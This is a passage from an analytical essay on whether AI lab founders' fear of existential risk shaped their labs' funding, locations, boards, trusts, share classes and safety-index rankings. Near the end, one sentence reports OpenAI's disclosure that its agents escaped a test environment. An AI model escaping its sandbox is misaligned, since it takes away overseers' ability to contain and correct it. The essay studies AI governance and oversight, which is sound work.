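LeCun shows that a researcher can found an ambitious AI lab without fearing its product. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero and runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. But his case is less useful for separating the two beliefs, because he also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he founded the company to pursue a different method. His lack of fear may come partly from his doubts about how close AGI is.

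Zuckerberg's push for superintelligence and LeCun's company both came after ChatGPT had made AI respectable and profitable. Earlier projects are a harder test because few investors cared about AGI then, but some people who weren't worried about existential risk were already trying to build it. Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build intelligent machines modelled on the human neocortex, and argued in 2015 that AI posed no existential threat. Ben Goertzel, an organiser of the AGI conferences, was working on his own AGI project in 2010 when he published an essay rejecting MIRI's view that such a system would probably destroy humanity.

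Neither project became a frontier lab. Technical choices probably explain DeepMind's and OpenAI's success better than fear does. They used deep neural networks, which turned out to improve with more data and computing power, while Hawkins and Goertzel relied on other designs. A list of today's frontier labs leaves out most of the people who tried to build AGI early, so it exaggerates how closely early AGI work and fear went together.

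Fear of AI also seems to make most people want to wait for AGI. Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, while people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent wanted more caution. Most safety researchers in the sample wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo took AGI seriously and feared it, and none founded a frontier lab.

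Fear of AGI does little to explain why someone would build it unless they also distrust whoever might build it first, as Altman distrusted Google and Amodei's group distrusted OpenAI's leaders. DeepMind had no such rival in 2010, and its founding can be explained mostly by conviction and scientific ambition. OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to explain without their founders' fear.

### Who introduced and funded the founders

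A founder's fear might also matter because of the people the founder meets through it. In 2010 DeepMind needed an investor, and hardly any were willing to back AGI. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, through Yudkowsky, at the time of a conference MIRI ran in San Francisco. Thiel was one of MIRI's main donors and became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

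Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky regards both labs as dangerous, so Altman was partly teasing him, but the remark fits what is known about DeepMind's first investment.

Amodei's connections came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often see AI as a leading threat. He had several in-depth conversations with GiveWell's staff while choosing a charity for his 2009 donation, and wrote a guest post about the decision for its blog. These conversations were about global poverty and took place years before the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy.

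These friendships later overlapped with the funding and oversight of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017), the foundation Karnofsky then ran, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board with a role in overseeing safety. At the time, Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother.

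When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, Tallinn led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Amazon and Google, which had commercial reasons to invest, later put in larger sums.

These links mattered more for some labs than for others. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion in 2015, so it would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy's grant, which mainly bought influence. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 and could probably have found other investors. DeepMind had the fewest alternatives. If Thiel had declined, Hassabis and Legg might have taken years to find another investor. But Thiel was also a venture capitalist looking for unusual companies, and MIRI's conference may simply have been where he heard about one.

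### Where believers live and where labs are

MIRI began in Atlanta and moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded and ten before OpenAI. Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* quotes MIRI's explanation that the move should help it stay in touch with donors and find staff and collaborators. GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in early 2013, partly to coordinate closely with the foundation Good Ventures, according to a planning record from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. GiveWell then shared an office there with Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set up.

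The 2019 Effective Altruism Survey shows roughly where the movement's members lived. This table lists its counts for seven places alongside the labs founded there.

| Place | Respondents | Labs compared here |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 162 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (with Tel Aviv), Meta (with New York and London) |
| London | 134 | DeepMind, Meta (part) |
| New York | 95 | Meta (part) |
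| Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts | 66 | None |
| Oxford | 44 | None |
| Toronto | 35 | Cohere |
| Paris | 19 | Mistral, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs |

This supports the location claim less strongly than it first appears to. Every lab with a worried founder began in the Bay Area or London, the two places with the most respondents. The Bay Area had about 2% of the American population but 21.5% of the American respondents, and London had 9% of the British population but 43% of the British respondents. But comparing effective altruists with the whole population makes the clustering look more unusual than it is, because effective altruism recruits heavily among graduates and technology workers, who are concentrated in the same places.

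A survey from 2019 also can't show who lived in London in 2010, when effective altruism barely existed. By 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind had given people worried about existential risk a reason to move to these cities, so the labs may have caused some of the clustering.

Places with many believers and few engineers, or the reverse, help show which group attracts labs. Oxford had a dense community of people worried about AI, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but far fewer engineers and investors than London, and no frontier lab began there. Paris and Toronto had fewer effective altruists than Oxford but many AI researchers, and three of the labs in the comparison began there. In this small set of cases, researchers attracted labs, and believers alone were not enough to attract them.

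The founders of labs elsewhere also stayed near an employer, a university or a business they already had. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and DeepMind in Paris. Cohere's founders came out of Toronto, where Hinton had taught for decades and Google had opened a research office. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Hangzhou, Qwen is part of Alibaba, and DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund.

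Labs whose founders worried about existential risk also opened where the founders had ties or could hire researchers. Altman and Musk both lived in California when they planned OpenAI, and it opened close to Stanford, Berkeley and Google, hiring Sutskever from Google. Anthropic's founders stayed in the city where they had worked for OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence said it chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv because its founders had roots there and could recruit technical talent. Musk and Sutskever had helped start OpenAI before founding xAI and Safe Superintelligence, so all four Bay Area labs trace back to one choice of location. The only other location chosen by this group was London.

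DeepMind is the most revealing case, because its founders could have gone to Silicon Valley and had American money. Hassabis grew up in London and had met Legg at UCL. Ahmed reports that Hassabis told an audience in 2026 that he wanted to show what Britain could do, but that "the main thing" was the talent, which American companies were overlooking. He expected to have no competition for four or five years. In Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*, Suleyman credits part of the start-up's success to being "somewhat removed" from Silicon Valley's way of doing things.

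These are recollections by successful people, who tend to remember good reasons for what they did, but the reasons they give are ordinary business ones. Hassabis has argued that the world needs more than one centre of thinking to balance AI's risks against its benefits, so this concern may have strengthened his wish to remain in London after Google bought the company. Nothing suggests that he chose the city to be near people who feared extinction. His connection to those people was in California, and although it brought DeepMind money, the lab stayed in London.

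The Bay Area also has many AI leaders who are not worried about existential risk. Hawkins's Numenta was there, and so was Google Brain, which Andrew Ng helped start in 2011. In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If living among worried people makes founders worry, Ng, Hawkins and Zuckerberg are exceptions.

Money is a simpler explanation for the overlap. People who made fortunes in Silicon Valley funded AI companies and the groups that warned about them, and some investors funded both. MIRI relocated closer to its donors, and GiveWell relocated closer to a foundation funded with Facebook shares. The risk communities and the labs could have ended up near each other even if neither had influenced the other.

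Living near each other may still have mattered. A contributor quoted by the Alignment Forum argued that moving to the Bay Area was one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, because it let people find collaborators for new organisations. Amodei's friendships and his later choice of investors show how that could work. Concern about AI probably had more influence on who joined whom within the Bay Area than on the choice to locate there.

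### Whether place shapes belief

Where founders live might shape their fear of AI, rather than the reverse, because they absorb the opinions of the people around them. The best evidence for this is the contrast between American and Chinese leaders. Parekh compared fourteen prominent voices on AI, four of them Chinese. Most of the other ten named loss of control as the main danger, with Zuckerberg and LeCun as the exceptions. Parekh concluded that Chinese leaders were not writing the same kind of essay, and found that the four Chinese entries contained no predictions of when powerful AI would arrive.

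Reporting from September 2026 is similar. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, writes that Chinese developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy and concentrate on overtaking the United States. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, gives confidence in the state as one explanation for the scepticism. If an AI system went out of control, Beijing might simply cut the power, shut down the internet and detain whoever was responsible.

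Chinese founders also have the ambition to build AGI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting at which Liang Wenfeng made clear that DeepSeek was devoted to it. Martin Chorzempa, an economist Thompson interviewed, says the Chinese lab Moonshot has the same goal. These labs support the common-cause account in one respect, because their leaders seem to have the conviction without publicly expressing fear. But all of them began large-scale work on language models after OpenAI had shown what was possible, so their example can't show what drove the first founders.

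Thompson's interviewees suggest several ways place could matter. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks American developers have tried to build the futures they read about in science fiction as children. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points to differences in resources. China has fewer advanced chips and a strong robotics industry, and its researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through contact with the physical world. Americans have abundant chips and more often expect software to improve itself suddenly. Sudden improvement leaves less time to correct mistakes, so people who expect it have more reason to be afraid.

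Chorzempa's less flattering explanation is that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can borrow American labs' safety work. A company that is behind could then be relaxed about the danger even if it believes the danger is real. If so, a lab's position in the race, as well as its country, would influence its leaders' apparent beliefs.

People can evidently build AI to keep it from a rival without believing that it could kill everyone. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu gave reasoning that resembles the American founders' but lacks the fear of extinction. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year, but wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway. He dreaded a future in which a few companies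 controlled the best AI, distrusted Anthropic most of all, and had joined DeepSeek because it gave its models away.

Where the founders lived cannot explain all of their beliefs. Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his warning about superintelligent machines at a Swiss research institute before he moved to London. Altman is a more likely example of local influence, since Amodei and others in the Bay Area read a draft of one of his 2015 posts. But he sought their comments because he was already interested, and nobody knows what he would have thought if he had lived in another city.

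Chinese leaders' public statements may also differ from their private views. Liu broke off one passage of his post because he feared it would not get past the censors. A Chinese founder who believed AI might cause human extinction would have had little reason to say so while the government was promoting the technology across the economy.

That may be changing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, though the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown. In the same weeks Z.ai was aiming to make its next model "fully self-training". If the heads of Chinese labs now begin to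 warn of extinction, it will be hard to tell whether they are worried, because the Party has already made such warnings acceptable.

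## How belief shaped ownership, boards and founding promises

When founders who feared AI set up a lab or sold shares in it, they could give someone the legal power to stop a dangerous project, even if stopping it would cost investors money. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to release. An unusual legal form matters only if it changes who holds one of these powers.

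Four of the five labs with worried founders have tried an arrangement meant to put safety or the public interest ahead of investors' returns. DeepMind's founders negotiated one with Google, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic created a trust, and xAI was briefly a benefit corporation. Safe Superintelligence has no similar arrangement, and none has been reported at the seven comparison labs. If four of the twelve labs had adopted such arrangements at random, the chance that all four had worried founders would be 5 in 495, or about 1%. Counting each group of linked labs as one case, as before, raises the chance to 1 in 28.

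This pattern is clearer than the one for location, but it doesn't show that fear motivated the arrangements or that they work. A founder who simply wants to stay in charge also has good reason to keep investors away from the board.

### DeepMind's conditions for Google

DeepMind began as an ordinary British company, and its founders won safeguards only when they sold it in January 2014. Google reportedly agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an ethics board oversee the use of the lab's AI. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* described a more ambitious document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Facebook reportedly offered more money but would not accept such a board. If the founders did give up money for their conditions, that suggests they took the danger seriously, although they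 may also have wanted to keep Google from controlling their research.

The conditions were of little use to them. Google never named the members of the ethics board, which met only once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and after the sale the people with the most reason to enforce this one worked for Google, which had made the promises.

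DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to loosen Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for an independent legal structure like those used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power, because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

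The military condition seems to have been no stronger. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Pichai can replace Hassabis and has the final say on what Google releases. Page and Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so Page, who reportedly dismissed the fear held by DeepMind's founders, has more formal power over the lab than any of them.

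### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

The promise that Amodei tried to protect in the Microsoft deal comes from the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. If a careful rival that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would help it instead of competing with it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI explained that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. A founder who only wanted power would not offer to help a competitor reach AGI first, so this promise is among the best evidence that fear shaped OpenAI's rules.

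It is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close that rival is to AGI, and whether OpenAI is behind. A lab roughly level with its competitors can always say that the condition does not apply. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, well within two years, but OpenAI gave no sign of treating this as a trigger.

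In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The voting rule addresses a real danger that directors might put their own money first. The cap of 100 times matters only to people who think their company could become one of the most valuable in history, so it is better evidence of a belief that AGI was coming than of a fear of it.

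### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was returning and most of them were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

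Formally, the structure worked as its designers intended. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. But the directors could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft offered to hire them, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Many employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

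A board can't stop a lab if nearly everyone who works there can continue the work at another company the following week. The result might have been different at a lab where most of the staff shared the directors' worries. This is one reason hiring people who share a founder's beliefs may protect those beliefs better than a legal document.

The crisis is a poor test of whether a board would act on a fear of extinction. An independent review concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, so the two explanations overlap. But even in her account, the directors were not trying to block a particular dangerous model.

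Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during those same few days. This may be the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a rival, but the directors were looking for new leadership, not carrying out the Charter.

### OpenAI after 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI also removed the cap on profits. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

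OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company but abandoned the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Its founding as a nonprofit in 2015 therefore still constrained it ten years later. This is perhaps the best example of imprinting among the labs, and it depended on public officials with independent legal powers. No official has a comparable say over how xAI or Meta is organised.

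After an internal group assesses a model, Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such halt.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this protects the public better than earlier proposals would have. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One exception is the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who serves only on the foundation's board. Another is Christiano, the former OpenAI safety researcher, who became a foundation director in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but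 not vote.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding, but its leaders did not think this was enough. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Under that form alone, shareholders would still elect the whole board and could replace any director who put safety ahead of profit.

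In 2023 Anthropic gave special shares to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust would also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

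Critics doubted that the trust could defy investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. More than two years later, on 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

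By 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave its directors a majority for the first time. They lost it in May, when the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps resigned. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had still not replaced Kreps on 7 October.

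The vacancy mattered because it left the board with three members appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For over four months, he could have won any vote in which the two groups opposed each other. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, but if they had expected to need their majority soon, they would probably have filled the seat faster.

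### The founders' share

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its founders also gained extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes it as the first such power for Anthropic's leaders, meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic set out five classes of shares. Three of them carry votes but no right to profits.

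| Class | Who holds it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share and a claim on profits |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | A claim on profits but no general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The right to elect and remove most directors |
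| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

The single F share always outweighs the A shares. If every public shareholder voted for a resolution and the founders' company voted against it, the resolution would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, and selling more shares would not change that. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder owns about 240 million A shares, and their stakes together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote.

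No single founder controls the F share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The founders' majority in the general vote lets them elect only three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four, one of whom needs additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A board majority normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so if all four seats were filled, the trust's directors could remove Amodei from that job against the founders' wishes. The founders could still keep him on the board by re-electing him to one of their three seats. The F share therefore protects Amodei from angry investors but not from a dismissal like Altman's in 2023. A threat by the staff to leave, like the one that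 followed Altman's dismissal, might protect him.

Selling Anthropic or rewriting its charter is harder. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve either change before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's directors can block it on the board and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote.

It is less clear who decides whether to release a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework left such decisions to the chief executive and the responsible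 scaling officer, who had to report them to the board and the trust. A board majority could still order a halt or replace the chief executive, but only if the directors learned of the danger in time.

Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders will generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". They do have one unusual right under Delaware law. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its duty to balance profit with its public purpose if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could use this right to argue that Anthropic was neglecting safety, but someone harmed by Claude who owned no shares could not.

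Large investors have ways to apply pressure besides voting, and a lab that can ignore shareholder votes may still have to heed the companies that provide its computers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors test whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed target. Zinner points out that having such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

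Changing the trust's powers requires several groups to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This gives employees a formal role in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's staff won informally. Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An outsider who bought most of the A shares would then need more than one election to replace the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would still limit the outsider's control.

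### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the comparison labs

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, xAI had dropped that status. The company did not announce the change, and CNBC discovered it in state records more than a year later. Nobody outside xAI had the power to object. SpaceX now owns the lab, and Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes.

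Safe Superintelligence chose an ordinary for-profit structure, Reuters reported in September 2024. This is surprising because Sutskever had used OpenAI's unusual structure to dismiss its chief executive, though he may have concluded that such structures don't work. He promised to protect the lab from commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and Sutskever refused, according to CNBC. His refusal shows that a founder with ordinary control can turn down money, but the lab's caution depends on Sutskever staying in charge and not changing his mind.

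The following table compares these labs with three that have no worried founder.

| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Who decides on releases | Who can change these powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive | Google's management | Alphabet, through Page and Brin's votes |
| OpenAI | Its board, which the foundation appoints | Altman or a delegate, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The foundation, within conditions agreed with two states |
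| Anthropic | Its board, most of which the trust elects | Management, under the board | Board and founders together, with further votes for the trust's powers |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its board, whose voting rules are private | Sutskever | Unknown |
| Meta | In effect, only Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| Mistral | The founders and main investors | Its management | The founders and main investors |
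| DeepSeek | Liang | Liang | Liang |

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Mistral is an ordinary private French company. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, bought about 11% of it in 2025 and took a seat on its strategy advisory committee. Chinese corporate records from early 2025 put Liang's share of DeepSeek at about 84%. If one of these labs built a dangerous model, safety would depend on the judgement of the lab's leaders and on the law. The same is true of xAI, despite Musk's warnings about AI.

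Alibaba, the parent of the Qwen team, has an unusual arrangement in which a partnership of its senior managers, who choose their own successors, can nominate a majority of its directors. This is a little like Anthropic's trust, although Alibaba's partners run the business and own shares in it. Alibaba created the arrangement to preserve its culture and its managers' control, not out of fear of AI.

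### Fear of AI or control by founders

Many of these arrangements could reflect either concern about existential risk or a wish to keep control of the company. Public benefit status gives directors legal protection if they delay a dangerous product, but it also helps founders justify lower profits to shareholders. Staggered board terms can keep a reckless buyer from gaining control of a powerful AI system, but companies used them to resist hostile takeovers long before AGI was a common concern.

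A wish for control can't explain OpenAI's promise to help a rival or a committee of outsiders that can halt a release. It can't easily explain Anthropic's trust either, because a founder who only wanted to stay in charge would not let other people choose most of the board. But fear of extinction isn't the only reason to set up a trust. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave its voting shares to a purpose trust in 2022 to protect its environmental aims, and a nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

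The choice of trustees also weakens the trust's link to concern about extinction. Christiano was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. When Anthropic filed to go public, the four serving trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. None had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may be well qualified to notice dishonesty or recklessness, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

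Anthropic's founder share looks much more like ordinary founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures in Lichtenberg's article. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to the one at Palantir, a data company whose three founders also together control a large block of votes. Smaller details also suggest founder control. Daniela Amodei sits on the board committee that receives advance notice of new trustees, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

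Founders might still want control because they fear AI. In the filing, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Herbst sees the same attitude in all the lab chiefs, writing that each "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". If this is right, the belief leads founders both to create safeguards and to keep power for themselves, so we can't tell worried founders from ambitious ones by their voting power.

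The founder share lapses when most of the founders have gone, while the trust's power has no expiry date. This is some evidence of sincere belief, because people who mainly wanted power would have less reason to arrange it. Anthropic's founders seem willing to let trustees, but not shareholders, remove them, as we would expect if they sincerely feared commercial pressure. xAI's history better fits a desire for control, because Musk kept his own power and gave up the only feature that served a public purpose.

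Founders and managers have used their control more often than anyone has used the safeguards. Musk dropped xAI's public benefit corporation status, Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, and Google ended DeepMind's bid for independence. DeepMind's ethics board met once, and OpenAI has never announced that it was helping a rival under its Charter. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. Anthropic's trust has elected directors, but there are no reports that it has removed one or that its directors have blocked a release.

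A safeguard that has never been used may still influence decisions. Executives who expect a committee or a trust's directors to object may drop a risky plan before anyone votes on it. OpenAI's abandoned attempt to end its nonprofit's control is a partial example, since the company changed course after talking to the attorneys general, before either had gone to court. Outsiders learned of that case because OpenAI had announced the original plan, but they would probably never hear about a dangerous launch that executives cancelled because they expected objections.

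## Whether labs with worried founders score better on safety practice

The broadest comparison of AI labs' safety practices comes from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. About twice a year, it asks a panel of outside experts to grade the leading companies. In summer 2026, labs with worried founders took the top three places out of nine, but xAI, whose founder Elon Musk is also worried, came seventh.

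### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent each company a survey about practices it had not made public. The indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release
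- current harms, including how models behave and what has gone wrong
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing, which covers public warnings and lobbying as well as technical disclosure

Seven reviewers, mostly academics, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with small adjustments for pluses and minuses. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

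The table also includes scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies.

| Place in 2026 | Company | Worried founder? | Summer 2026 score | Winter 2025 score | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | 2.67 | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | 2.31 | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | 2.08 | Yes |
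| 4 | Meta | No | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 5 | Z.ai | No record | 0.88 | 1.12 | Yes |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | No record | 0.87 | 0.98 | No |
| 7 | xAI | Yes | 0.65 | 1.17 | No |
| 8 | DeepSeek | No record | 0.47 | 1.02 | No |
| 9 | Mistral | No record | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Even Anthropic earned only a C+, so a high rank means a company is more careful than its rivals, not that the reviewers thought it was safe. The grades predate OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test environment. Safe Superintelligence, the fifth lab with a worried founder, is missing because the institute grades only companies that have released highly capable models.

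### How easily chance could produce the ranking

The four labs with worried founders average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. A simple test of this gap adds up the four labs' ranks. The labs placed 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 7th, for a total of 13, and the lowest possible total is 10. Of the 126 ways to place four labs among nine, 7 give a total of 13 or less. If founders' beliefs had nothing to do with the scores, the four labs would do this well or better about 5.6% of the time. The same kind of test on the scores themselves gives 4 in 126, or 3.2%, because the top three labs are so far ahead of most of the others.

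The answer depends heavily on which labs are in the comparison.

| Comparison | Places of labs with worried founders | How often chance does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, all nine companies | 1, 2, 3 and 7 | 7 in 126 (5.6%) |
| Summer 2026, without Google DeepMind | 1, 2 and 6 of 8 | 7 in 56 (12.5%) |
| Summer 2026, linked labs as one case | 1 and 2 of 7 | 1 in 21 (4.8%) |
| Summer 2026, American-owned companies only | 1, 2, 3 and 5 of 5 | 2 in 5 (40%) |
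| Winter 2025, all eight companies | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 in 70 (1.4%) |

Leaving out Google DeepMind matters because its founders no longer have the final say there. Treating OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as one case, with an average score of 1.86, adjusts for the overlap among their founders but hides xAI's low score.

Comparing only American-owned companies removes most differences in law, press and hiring, but it leaves Meta as the only comparison lab. Meta came fourth of the five, and a lab ranked at random would come fourth or fifth 40% of the time. Even last place would occur by chance 20% of the time, so this comparison could not have provided strong evidence.

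The winter 2025 result is much weaker than it looks. xAI came fourth by only 0.05 points. If it had scored 0.08 lower, it would have come sixth, and the probability would have risen from 1.4% to 5.7%. The two editions also don't count as separate tests, because six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also graded the companies in 2025 and much of the evidence was the same.

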